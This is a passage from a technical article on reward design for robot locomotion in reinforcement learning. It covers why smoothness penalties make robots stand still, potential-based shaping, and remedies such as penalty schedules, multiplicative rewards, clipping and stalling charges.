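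J(π, proxy) − λ√χ²(π, base), with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation, σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy, and χ² measures how much the occupancy measures of the two policies differ. Suppose the base policy uses each gait 33% of the time and stands still for the remaining 1%, and smoothness is the only reward. The correlation falls to 0.69, and λ is about 0.63. Relative to the base policy:

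- Standing still gains 2.97 in smoothness and loses 6.22 for the departure, a net loss of 3.25.
- The skilled gait gains 0.97 and loses 0.89, a net gain of 0.08.

The method therefore favours the skilled gait even though the reward has no term for walking. It gets the gait from the base policy, so it is of little use to an engineer whose robot has never walked. If the base policy mostly stood still, the method would keep the new policy mostly standing still too.

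In a traffic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues used average speed as a proxy for short journeys. Without the remedy, the controlled cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which let traffic already on the motorway go faster. The true reward was −2,280 under the base policy, −57,380 without the remedy, and −1,150 with the best version of the remedy.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition of hacking and calls it less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains a policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Its derivation shows that the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be in situations the base policy never reaches. So even plentiful data from walking robots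 can't establish that smoothness is a good sign in a robot that has stopped.

### Two objections to the label

Standing still at a weight of 0.5 is the correct solution to an ordinary trade-off if that weight reflects how much the engineer wants to limit movement, perhaps because the motors wear out quickly and the walk isn't urgent. Usually, though, an engineer who saw both robots would choose the one that walks and lower the weight. In that case the reward was a poor proxy for what the engineer wanted, even though the algorithm succeeded in maximising it.

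The other objection applies at a weight of 0.1, where the skilled gait earns the highest reward but training fails to find it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) draws a general distinction between a trained system failing to satisfy its training objective and that objective being a poor proxy for the true goal. A robot that stands still at 0.1 has the first problem, so better optimisation would help, though longer training alone may not if the robot has stopped exploring.

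| Penalty weight | What the engineer wants | Best description | Effect of a better search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.055 | Walking | No conflict | Finds a better gait |
| 0.055 to 0.32 | Walking | Failed optimisation | Finds the skilled gait |
| Above 0.32 | Walking | Goodhart's law | Finds standing still more reliably |
| Above 0.32 | Rest, at this price of movement | Correct trade-off | Finds standing still, as intended |

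In the second row, a Goodhart effect can still occur during training. If a robot starts with the clumsy gait at a weight of 0.1 and then learns to stand still, its total reward rises from 0.10 to 0.37 while its task reward falls from 0.70 to 0.37. A better search would eventually undo this effect.

Pan and colleagues observed the outcome predicted in the third row. They rewarded a controlled car for the average speed of all traffic near a motorway junction. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left its passengers stuck.

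A weak optimiser can protect against a flawed objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a flawed proxy can produce better results than today's if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, although a sufficiently capable agent would cause a catastrophe with it. The theorem concerns far more powerful systems than a walking robot, but the example is loosely similar. At a weight of 0.5, a robot that already walks may keep walking only because the search is too weak to find standing still.

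## Can reward shaping prevent it?

At a penalty weight of 0.1, the robot in the invented example can end up standing still even though its skilled gait scores higher. An engineer might try adding a reward for forward progress to get it moving. *Reward shaping* means adding rewards of this kind to guide training. A badly chosen one can change which policy scores best, but the shaping theorem describes a form of added reward that never changes the best policy.

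### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that took it towards the goal and lost none on the other half.

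The slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the problem with a row of positions. The agent loses 1 point per move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forwards and a move back then gain (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 point together, so without discounting the agent can gain more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If each move away from the goal loses an extra 3 points, the two moves together lose 2 points, and the agent no longer gains by repeating them.

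### The shaping theorem

The corrected reward in Klassen's example gives each position a value (0, 3, 6 and 9) and pays the agent the difference when it moves. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. Let the *potential* Φ(s) be any number that the designer assigns to state s, such as the robot's distance from its starting point. *Potential-based shaping* adds

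F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The theorem states that the policies that are best with this extra reward are exactly those that are best without it.

To see why, add up the discounted extra rewards over n steps:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Fₙ₋₁ = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The last term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), shrinks to zero if the task never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the robot starts but not on what it does. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. This is true even if the potential is a poor guide to the task, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points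 out.

If episodes end, the designer has to set the potential to zero in every final state. Otherwise, the shaping can favor the worse goal, as Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. In one example, an agent chooses between a goal that has a reward of 0 and a goal that has a reward of 100, and the designer has given them potentials of 1,000 and 10. If the starting potential is zero and there is no discounting, the agent gets a total of 1,000 for the first goal and 110 for the second. With both final potentials at zero, it gets 0 and 100. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the rule also applies when a time limit cuts an episode off.

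Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse: apart from rescaling the whole reward, no other kind of extra reward is safe in every possible environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that this doesn't mean all other extra rewards do harm. In the invented example, the skilled gait still ranks first with an action-rate penalty weighted at 0.02, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

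### Why an action-rate penalty falls outside the theorem

No potential can produce an action-rate penalty, even if the state includes the previous action so that the penalty, like a potential-based reward, depends only on s and s′.

The total action-rate penalty depends on the whole path of the actions, while the total of a potential-based reward, without discounting, depends only on the endpoints. Suppose a joint's target moves from 0 to 1 radian and the penalty has a weight of 1. The penalty is 1 if the target jumps there in one step, but only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if it moves in ten equal steps. If the target jumps to 1 and back to 0, the penalty is 2. A potential-based reward would total the same for the jump and the gradual move, and zero for the round trip.

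Discounting doesn't change the conclusion. Suppose a bounded potential Φ produced the penalty. From any state, the robot can repeat its previous command forever and incur no penalty. Each of those steps must satisfy γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = 0, so after n steps Φ(s) = γⁿΦ(sₙ). Because Φ is bounded and γ < 1, the right-hand side approaches zero as n grows. Φ must therefore be zero in every state, so it can't produce the penalty. The same argument applies to a torque penalty if the robot can let its joints go limp.

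*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the theorem to potentials that depend on the whole history of states. Such a potential can reproduce the action-rate penalty exactly if it is a running total of past penalties, scaled up to undo the discounting. But the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) then equals the total discounted penalty and doesn't vanish. If the designer sets the final potential to zero to restore the guarantee, the shaping reward at the last step cancels all the earlier penalties.

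A designer could instead use the negative of the latest action rate as the potential. The robot would then lose reward when its commands became jerkier and gain reward when they became smoother. Without discounting in the shaping term, a robot that shook at a constant rate would lose reward only when it started shaking.

Potentials that depend on the action as well as the state don't solve the problem either. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), they bias the learned value of each action by a different amount, which the agent has to correct for when choosing an action. The correction restores the original best policy, so it also removes any preference for smoothness that the potential introduced.

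A smoothness penalty can't serve its purpose and also keep the theorem's guarantee. The skilled gait and the shaky gait from the earlier example both earn a task reward of 1.00, with action rates of 2 and 4 respectively. A potential-based reward shifts both returns equally, so they stay tied. To make the skilled gait score higher, the designer needs a term that changes how policies rank. Depending on its weight, that term may also rank standing still first.

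### A weight that is safe for every successful policy

The designer can choose a weight low enough that no successful policy scores below an inactive one. Let Rₛ be the lowest task reward per step that counts as success, Rᵢ the highest that an inactive policy can earn, and Cₘₐₓ the highest action rate the robot can produce. With penalty weight w, a successful policy scores at least Rₛ − wCₘₐₓ, and an inactive policy scores at most Rᵢ. Every successful policy therefore scores higher if

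w < (Rₛ − Rᵢ) / Cₘₐₓ

Suppose success in the invented example means coming within 0.1 m/s of the commanded 0.5 m/s, which earns at least 0.96. Standing still earns 0.37, a difference of at least 0.59. If the robot has twelve joints with commands between −1 and 1, each command can change by at most 2 per step, so Cₘₐₓ is 12 × 2² = 48. The weight must then be below 0.59/48, or about 0.012.

This bound is far below the skilled gait's break-even weight of 0.32 because it protects even a robot that moves every joint from one limit to the other at each step. A designer who only wants to protect gaits with an action rate of up to 4 can use a weight of up to 0.15. At weights between 0.15 and 0.32, the skilled gait still earns more reward than standing still, but some rougher gaits that reach the commanded speed may not.

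The bound is lower for slow commands. At 0.25 m/s, standing still earns 0.78, so the largest penalty weight at which every successful policy still outscores standing still falls to about 0.004. At 0.1 m/s, standing still is within the tolerance and counts as success, so the designer needs a stricter definition of success before applying the bound.

The bound also allows failed attempts to score lower than inactivity, so training can still get stuck. In the mountain car example, 200 steps of full force subtract 20 points and reaching the goal adds 100, so any car that reaches the goal within 200 steps outscores a parked one. But a car that uses full force for 200 steps and reaches the goal with probability p scores 100p − 20 on average. This beats staying parked only if the car succeeds more than 20% of the time, which is unlikely early in training.

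### What a progress reward can change

A potential-based reward for progress can help in this situation by changing how the algorithm estimates the value of an action before it has learned the action's full consequences. The local optimum remains, however, because the reward shifts every policy's return equally. A policy that scored better than all its close variations still does.

Suppose the robot in the invented example trains in episodes of 100 steps, at 100 steps per second and without discounting. The potential is 200 times the distance travelled in metres, and zero in the final state. The robot collects reward as it moves forwards, and the last step takes it all back:

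| Penalty weight | Policy | Return without shaping | Shaping reward before the last step | Shaping reward at the last step | Return with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Standing still | 37 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| 0.1 | Clumsy gait | 10 | +40 | −40 | 10 |
| 0.1 | Skilled gait | 80 | +99 | −99 | 80 |
| 0.5 | Standing still | 37 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| 0.5 | Skilled gait | 0 | +99 | −99 | 0 |

At a weight of 0.1, the clumsy gait scores higher than standing still until the final deduction at the last step. An algorithm that evaluates actions by the next few rewards, and hasn't yet learned to predict that deduction, may therefore reinforce the clumsy gait. If the robot then improves to the skilled gait, it no longer needs the shaping, because the skilled gait scores higher than standing still even without it.

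At a weight of 0.5, the same reward may get the robot walking for a while. But standing still scores 37 points higher once the algorithm accounts for the deduction, so better training would make the robot stand still again. If the engineer forgot to set the final potential to zero, the skilled gait would score higher than standing still, because the shaping would act as an ordinary reward for distance. The engineer may want that, but it changes the objective, and the theorem no longer applies.

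How much a progress reward helps depends on the algorithm. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some algorithms that learn a value for each action, shaping has the same effect as starting those values at the potential. It works as a hint about which states are promising, and experience gradually overrides it. Shaping gives no such hint to an algorithm that compares only the returns of whole episodes. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the only task reward is for reaching a goal and the final potential is zero, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return. A car that almost reached the top of the hill gets the same return as one that never moved, and an effort penalty then gives the car that never moved the higher return. The paper's method leaves final potentials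 above zero to speed up learning, which gives up the guarantee that shaping won't change the optimal policy.

Müller and Kudenko tested shaping on a version of mountain car that has no effort penalty. The car loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal or the episode ends at 200 steps. They used the car's speed, scaled between 0 and 1, as the potential. This rewards the car for gaining momentum, although it has to slow down each time it changes direction.

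They also added a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. A constant of b/(γ − 1) adds b to each reward before the last step, so b = 1 cancels the point lost per step. In theory, this doesn't change which policy is best. But in ten training runs per setting, only agents trained with b = 0 or b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1 gave the best results. The agent without shaping wasn't reliable. A good potential can therefore determine whether an agent finds the goal, at least in a small problem where inactivity doesn't reduce the penalty.

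The sign of the potential can also affect inactivity. For a robot with a destination, a natural potential is minus the distance to it. If the robot stands 10 m away and γ is 0.99, it receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 per step for standing still. Walking at 0.5 m/s earns only slightly more, about 0.105. If the potential is instead the distance travelled, a robot walking at that speed starts to receive negative rewards after about half a metre. The totals still cancel, but a learner that tries one action and finds it rewarding may repeat it before testing anything better. In some of Müller and Kudenko's grid experiments, a large negative potential also made the end of an episode look rewarding to the agents, which kept returning to a square where the time limit had once stopped them.

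### A test on a running humanoid

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary and potential-based rewards on a simulated MIT Humanoid in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. The robot's arms were fixed, and the policy set target angles for its ten leg joints 100 times a second. All policies shared the same baseline reward, which gave up to 10 points per step for matching the commanded velocity and up to 5 for matching the turning rate, minus penalties for action rate, second difference, torque and other quantities.

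The researchers then added three reward terms, for an upright body, a body height of 0.6 m, and leg joints that are symmetrical and not twisted. They trained one group of policies with these terms added directly at every step, a second with the terms in potential-based form, and a third with the baseline reward alone. Each group had ten training runs, and the researchers compared the groups by the baseline reward.

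| | Baseline only | Direct terms | Potential-based terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final baseline reward | Middle | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| Variance between runs | 2.025 | 1.905 | 0.946 |
| Gait | Legs turned inwards, often failed in fast turns | Legs straight | Legs straight |
| Average body height | – | 0.596 m | 0.639 m |

The potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally, which fits the theory. Jeon and colleagues note that potential-based rewards leave the *policy gradient* unchanged. This is the direction in which algorithms like theirs adjust the network, so shaping can affect training only through errors in the algorithm's estimate of it.

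The clearer benefit was that the weights needed less tuning. The researchers varied each term's weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Large direct weights lowered the policies' baseline reward, especially for the upright-body term, because a running robot's torso naturally leans and sways. The potential-based policies performed much more consistently across the range.

Training was unstable with the discount factor in the shaping formula, so the researchers used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the algorithm still discounted rewards with γ = 0.99. They acknowledge that this sacrifices the guarantee. If the task continues indefinitely, the discounted total becomes

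−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The second part is an ordinary reward for a high potential, at 1% of the potential's weight. Even at ten times the tuned weight, it therefore creates only a tenth of the preference that a direct reward at the tuned weight would create, which may partly explain why the weights mattered so little. For a potential based on distance travelled, however, the same change produces a plain reward for speed, which can make walking the best policy where standing still was best before.

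Jeon and colleagues kept the action-rate and torque penalties in their ordinary form in all three groups, so their experiment doesn't test whether shaping prevents the inactivity that such penalties cause. It does suggest a way to reduce another incentive to stand still, which comes from rewarding posture directly. A robot standing upright at the right height gets the full posture reward at every time step, while a running robot loses some of it as its body sways. In the potential-based form that Jeon and colleagues used, a robot that holds its posture earns nothing further from the posture terms. A designer can therefore make these terms potential-based if they are only meant to guide training, but has to keep the smoothness penalty in its ordinary form if the finished gait should be smooth.

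## Which changes to the reward help?

Potential-based shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies, so it can't help when a smoothness penalty makes standing still rank too high. Engineers have tried several changes that do change the ranking, at least for part of training. The table below applies them to the invented example, in which the robot should walk at 0.5 m/s and the penalty weight is 0.1. T is the task reward, C is the action rate, and S is a different speed reward, 1 − (speed error / commanded speed)².

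| Change | Reward per step | Standing still | Clumsy gait | Skilled gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | T − 0.1C | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Weaker penalty early in training | T − 0.03C | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Multiplication | T × exp(−0.1C) | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Speed reward that is zero at rest | S − 0.1C | 0 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Zero at rest, with multiplication | S × exp(−0.1C) | 0 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
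| Clipping | max(0, T − 0.1C) | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Smoothness bonus of at most 0.3 | T + 0.3 × exp(−C/3) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 1.15 |
| Charge of 0.3 for standing still | T − 0.1C − 0.3 if still | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The skilled gait scores highest in every row, but the rows differ in whether a robot that has found only the clumsy gait would score higher by stopping.

### Raising the penalties gradually

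Hwangbo and colleagues, who saw ANYmal stand still under high penalties, multiplied every cost except the one for the task itself by a factor k. It starts at 0.3 and grows at each training iteration j:

kⱼ₊₁ = kⱼ^0.997

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power just below 1 makes it slightly larger, so k rises slowly towards 1 without reaching it. It is 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The researchers recommend a starting value low enough to prevent the initial tendency to stand still, and they suspect that many other rising schedules would work about as well. The same factor also scaled the disturbances applied to the robot, which made early training easier still.

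In the example, a factor of 0.3 reduces the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.03, and the clumsy gait scores higher than standing still. This lasts until the factor reaches 0.55, which takes 233 iterations under this rule. By the time the penalty reaches its full weight, the robot needs a gait that still scores higher than standing still. Any gait that reaches the commanded speed with an action rate below 6.3 is enough, so the robot doesn't need to have learned the skilled gait by then.

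A schedule can tie the penalties to the robot's progress instead of a deadline. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *Shape Your Body*, trained single policies to control up to 50 different legged robots. They multiplied the penalties by a coefficient between 0 and 1 that depends on performance, so a struggling policy doesn't get heavier penalties just because time has passed. If training stalls, however, the penalties may never reach full strength, which would leave a jerky gait.

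Aractingi and colleagues used a simpler schedule for Solo12, with a factor that rises linearly from zero to one, and tested it with three training runs per setting. Without the schedule, learning was slower, the runs varied more, and the final average reward was lower. The separate reward terms explain these results, because the runs without the schedule kept the penalties low but followed the commanded speed poorly. A robot trained on the speed reward alone followed the command fully but incurred very high penalties.

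This is good evidence that the schedule helped, although the article doesn't report how many of the unscheduled robots stood still. The scheduled runs' higher reward at the start of training is weaker evidence, since it may only reflect the smaller penalties.

Solo12's training also started with low commanded speeds and raised them over time, which could work against the penalty schedule. At the top speed of 1.5 m/s, perfect tracking earns 5.37 more per step than standing still. At a tenth of that speed, 0.15 m/s, it earns only 0.13 more, about a fortieth as much. If the penalties have already reached a tenth of their full weight when commands are this slow, standing still can compare better with moving than it will later in training, unless the slow gait is also much smoother.

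No schedule helps if the final weight is above the break-even weight. Suppose a schedule multiplies the example's weight of 0.5 by a factor that rises from zero to one. The robot may well learn the skilled gait, but once the factor passes 0.63, standing still scores higher than that gait, just as it would have without a schedule. If the factor starts at 0.3, the robot might not start moving, because the initial weight of 0.15 is already too high for the clumsy gait.

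### Multiplying instead of subtracting

A penalty can also enter the reward as a factor:

r = T × exp(−wC)

Liang and colleagues similarly multiplied their whole reward by a factor that shrinks with jerky actions and collisions. Jerky actions therefore remove a share of the task reward rather than a fixed amount. A clumsy robot that earns little task reward loses less, and jerky actions can't make its total reward negative.

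The break-even weight becomes

w* = ln(R₁/R₀) / C₁

where R₁ and C₁ are the task reward and action rate of the gait, and R₀ is the task reward for standing still. For the clumsy gait it rises from 0.055 to 0.107, and for the skilled gait from 0.32 to 0.5. That is an improvement, but a weight of 0.1 is only just low enough. The clumsy gait's lead over standing still is 0.015, which a learning algorithm could easily miss among the random variations of training.

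Multiplying the task reward by a smoothness factor can't do more than this while a motionless robot earns a task reward of 0.37. The motionless robot has a smoothness factor of 1, so it keeps all of that reward. If standing still earned no task reward, the product would be zero at any penalty weight.

One team in a 2018 competition used a speed reward with this property. Kidziński, Ong and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics*, describe the contest, in which 425 teams trained controllers for a simulated human body with 19 muscles and one prosthetic leg. The body had to walk at a requested speed and direction. For the first seven hours of training, Aleksei Shpilman's team, which came sixth, used

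r = 1 − ‖v_cmd − v‖² / ‖v_cmd‖²

where v_cmd is the requested velocity and v the actual one. A body at rest scores 0 whatever the request, as long as the request isn't zero, and perfect tracking scores 1. The team chose it because it punished early attempts less than the official reward did.

In the example, this formula is S. Even with ordinary subtraction, the clumsy gait narrowly beats standing still at a weight of 0.1. With multiplication, standing still scores 0 and both gaits score above 0 at every weight.

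The combination can reward a robot for shaking while it walks backwards. S is negative for such a robot, and shaking lowers the factor that multiplies S, which brings the product closer to zero. Setting negative values of S to zero before the multiplication prevents this, but then a robot moving the wrong way no longer earns more by slowing down.

After Shpilman's team changed the reward, the mean competition score over 100 random seeds rose from 8,355 to 9,098, out of a maximum of 10,000, and the frequency of falls dropped from 0.36 to 0.21. These figures combine the first reward with a harsher one that the team used later, and they don't measure how often the body stood still.

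The narrow speed formula discussed earlier divides the squared speed error by 0.005 instead of 0.25. With that formula, multiplication makes the clumsy gait score higher than standing still at weights up to about 5, but the gait still earns practically nothing.

### Clipping negative totals

Bohlinger and Peters combined their schedule with *clipping*, which replaces a negative total with zero. With k for the schedule's coefficient, their reward is

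r = max(0, speed and turning reward + k(0.05 − penalties)) + 0.05k

Clipping addresses a different failure, in which the robot falls on purpose. At a weight of 0.5, the clumsy gait scores −2.30 per step. If a fall ends the episode, the robot can avoid the negative rewards that would have followed by falling early. With clipping, no step can score below zero, so falling early no longer raises the total reward. The 0.05k outside the brackets makes staying upright worth slightly more than falling, even when the rest of the reward is zero.

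Clipping leaves the score for standing still at 0.37 because it is already positive. At a penalty weight of 0.5, clipping raises the clumsy gait's score from −2.30 to 0, which is still lower than standing still. The reward in *Shape Your Body* also has a break-even point between moving and standing still. It uses the same speed formula as the example, with a weight of 2, and gives up to 1 for turning at the commanded rate. At a straight-ahead command of 0.5 m/s, a motionless robot gets 1.74 of the possible 3. With the action-rate penalty at its full weight of 3.0, and no other penalties, perfect tracking scores higher than standing still only if the squared change in the action averages less than 0.42 per joint.

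Clipping applies to each step's reward separately, so it favours uneven movement. Suppose the clumsy gait's action rate alternates between 0 and 12, which still averages 6. At a weight of 0.1, its reward alternates between 0.70 and −0.50. Clipping raises the −0.50 to 0, which lifts the average from 0.10 to 0.35, almost level with standing still, although the robot moves no more smoothly. Clipping can also leave improvement unrewarded. At a weight of 0.5, the clumsy gait's reward stays at 0 when its action rate is halved from 6 to 3.

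### Smoothness as a limited bonus

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* rewards smooth commands instead of penalising jerky ones because of how the robot learns safety limits. When the robot breaks a limit, the algorithm multiplies the reward by 1 − δ, where δ is between 0 and 1 and grows with the size of the violation.

This scaling works badly with penalties. If a jerky movement has a penalty of 2 and also breaks a limit with δ = 0.5, the penalty shrinks to 1, so the movement is penalized less than if it had stayed within the limit. With δ = 1, the penalty disappears. Scaling works for a bonus because a violation always lowers it, for example from 0.8 to 0.4 when δ = 0.5. The study therefore turns its terms for power, smoothness and stability into rewards that are never negative and have a fixed maximum.

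As explained earlier, the bonus helps against inactivity because its maximum is low. The change of sign doesn't help, since a motionless robot still collects the full bonus. The bonus in the table, 0.3 × exp(−C/3), falls by about 0.1 per unit of action rate near rest, just like the ordinary penalty, yet the clumsy gait scores higher than standing still. With a bonus of exp(−C/10), which has the same slope near rest but a maximum of 1, standing still would score 1.37 and the clumsy gait only 1.25.

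Positive terms also increase the reward a robot loses by falling. A robot receives the bonus on every step while it stands safely, but if it falls, it forfeits the bonuses for the rest of the episode. Converting penalties into bonuses could therefore make a robot less likely to move when the task involves dangerous terrain.

The lunar robot's task reward discourages standing still in another way, by multiplying three factors. The robot has to bring its hand to a given position and orientation up to 2.5 m away, and the factors are the hand's position, the hand's orientation, and the body's distance from the target. Because they are multiplied, a robot that stays put can't make up for its distance by holding its hand at the right angle.

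For position, the factor is exp(−e/σ), where e is the error. σ is large when the robot is far from its target, so that a step forwards noticeably raises the reward, and small when the robot is close, so that it keeps improving its accuracy. This avoids the choice between a wide formula that rewards standing still and a narrow one that gives an untrained robot almost no reward. However, σ is reduced in steps, so the reward must drop whenever the robot crosses into a range with a smaller σ. If σ fell from 1 m to 0.5 m at an error of 0.5 m, for example, the factor would fall from 0.61 to 0.37, and a robot might learn to stop just outside that range. The trained policy reached a mean error of 3.22 cm, so it evidently didn't stop at such a boundary.

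### Charging the robot for standing still

The most direct remedy is to make inactivity expensive. Mattias Ljungström, who came fourth in the prosthetics competition, did this after his agents were "satisfied with standing still". The official reward per step was

10 − (squared error in velocity) − 0.001 × Σ(muscle activation)²

At a typical requested speed of 1.25 m/s, a body that stands still loses 1.56 points per step for missing the speed and keeps 8.44. The effort penalty can't explain the standing, since 19 fully active muscles reduce the reward by only 0.019. The risk of falling is a more likely cause. A fall ended the episode, so an attempt to walk risked 8.44 points per step to gain 1.56. If a failed attempt ended at once, walking would earn more than standing only with a success rate above 84%.

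Ljungström multiplied the velocity loss by 8 and capped it at 12. With a target speed of 1.25 m/s, standing still then scores −2, while perfect walking still scores 10. Kidziński and colleagues report his final score as 9,939, but this doesn't show how much the change helped, because he reports no run without it and also added penalties for straight knees, crossed legs and other faults.

If all policies last the whole episode and stay below the limit of 12, multiplying the task loss by 8 ranks them exactly as dividing the effort weight by 8 would. It is therefore an indirect way to lower an excessive smoothness weight. It also discourages policies from standing still to avoid falling, because standing still now scores worse than ending the episode early. This creates the opposite risk, since a body that can't yet walk now scores better by falling over than by staying upright. The penalty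 for standing still also depends on the requested speed, and below about 1.1 m/s, standing still earns a positive reward again.

Other designers deduct a fixed amount whenever the robot stalls. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a Unitree Go1 to run to a goal among obstacles at up to 3.1 m/s. The stalling penalty has a large weight, 20, but applies only if the robot is static, more than 2 m from the goal, and facing more than 105° away from it.

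The stalling penalty therefore doesn't apply to a robot that faces the goal and doesn't move. A separate term covers that case. It gives a reward of 10 × (forward speed)/4.5 to a robot that faces roughly the right way, and 10 to any robot within 0.5 m of the goal. A robot gets 6.9 for running towards the goal at 3.1 m/s, 10 for stopping at the goal, and 0 for stopping anywhere else. The speed term doesn't reward a robot that faces the wrong way for turning round, which is probably why He and colleagues needed the stalling penalty.

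In the walking example, a penalty of 0.3 for standing still makes it score just below the clumsy gait at a weight of 0.1. It also raises the skilled gait's break-even weight from 0.32 to about 0.47. But the penalty needs a definition of standing still, and the robot may find a movement that falls just outside it. The robot that rocks on the spot, with an action rate of 0.5, scores 0.32. If its body sways fast enough to count as moving, it avoids the penalty and easily outscores the clumsy gait. Measuring how far the robot is from where it was a second or two earlier, rather than its speed at one instant, would catch this.

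### Paying for the result at the end

A robot that must match a commanded speed at every moment has to weigh each movement against the penalty for making it. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, instead gave ANYmal a target position 1 to 5 m away and six seconds to reach it. The task reward comes only in the last second:

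r = 1 / (1 + d²)

where d is the distance to the target in metres. The robot can choose its own speed and route, and it still incurs penalties for torque, action rate, collisions, and the accelerations of its joints and feet.

Rudin and colleagues argue that minimising the penalties no longer works against the task, because the robot is free to minimise them as long as it arrives in time. This is true among robots that arrive, but a robot can also stay where it is. Going scores better than staying only if the reward for arriving is larger than the total penalty for the trip.

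Suppose the robot in the example has to cover 2.5 m in 500 steps, or five seconds, and receives 500/(1 + d²) on the last step, where d is the remaining distance in metres. Standing still earns 69. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the skilled gait reaches the target and earns 500 − 100 = 400. The clumsy gait stops 1.5 m short and ends at −146, so the robot has even less incentive to keep trying it than under the original reward.

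To get training started, the researchers added a reward for moving towards the target at any speed. The program removes this reward once the task reward reaches half its maximum. In the example, the added reward would have to be more than 0.43 per step for the clumsy gait to score higher than standing still. A robot that creeps forwards earns it in full, but won't get close enough to a distant target to earn much task reward.

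Rudin and colleagues also found that, with the late reward, their robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run. This happens because discounting makes a penalty count for less the later it comes, while the reward for arriving is the same whenever the robot sets off.

The following table compares three policies in the example with γ = 0.995. Running at 1 m/s doubles the size of the robot's movements, so its action rate is 8 instead of 2. The last column deducts 0.03 for each step the robot waits far from the target.

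| Policy | Total without discounting | Discounted total | Discounted total with waiting charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 69 | 5.7 | 0.1 |
| Walk steadily for 5 s | 400 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Wait 2.5 s, then run | 300 | 8.3 | 4.1 |

Without discounting, walking steadily is clearly best. With discounting, waiting and then running scores highest, although it incurs twice the penalty of walking, and even standing still beats walking. This is because the steady walker is penalized from the first step, while its reward is 500 steps away and discounted to 8% of its value.

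Rudin and colleagues countered this with what they describe as a small stalling penalty, applied on every step when the robot moves at less than 0.1 m/s and is more than 0.5 m from the target. In the example, a penalty of 0.03 per step is enough to make steady walking rank first. A penalty of that size corrects the timing of a robot that can already walk, but it would have to be about 0.56 to make the clumsy gait better than standing still. A discount factor closer to 1 also helps, and at 0.999 steady walking ranks first without any penalty.

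The full method worked well on difficult ground. The researchers compared it with a policy trained to match a commanded speed under the same penalties, and looked for the hardest terrain each could cross in 95% of simulated attempts:

| Terrain | Matching a commanded speed | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs, height of a step | 0.22 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 48° |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 1.2 m |
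| Pit, depth | 0.1 m | 0.95 m |

Much of this gain probably comes from the freedom to slow down before an obstacle and leap across it, which a constant speed command discourages. The comparison doesn't separate this benefit from the effect on inactivity or isolate the effect of the stalling penalty. Training also became less reliable. A reward that comes so late was harder for the algorithm to predict, and changing only the random seed could make a run fail.

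### Effort per metre

Rudin and colleagues also measured the squared torque their robots used per metre travelled. On this measure, the speed-matching policy was less efficient than theirs at low speeds and about equal at high speeds. A robot that stands still scores badly on this measure because it uses torque to hold itself up but covers no distance, so its torque per metre is infinite.

The same ratio could serve as a penalty during training:

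r = T − w × effort / speed

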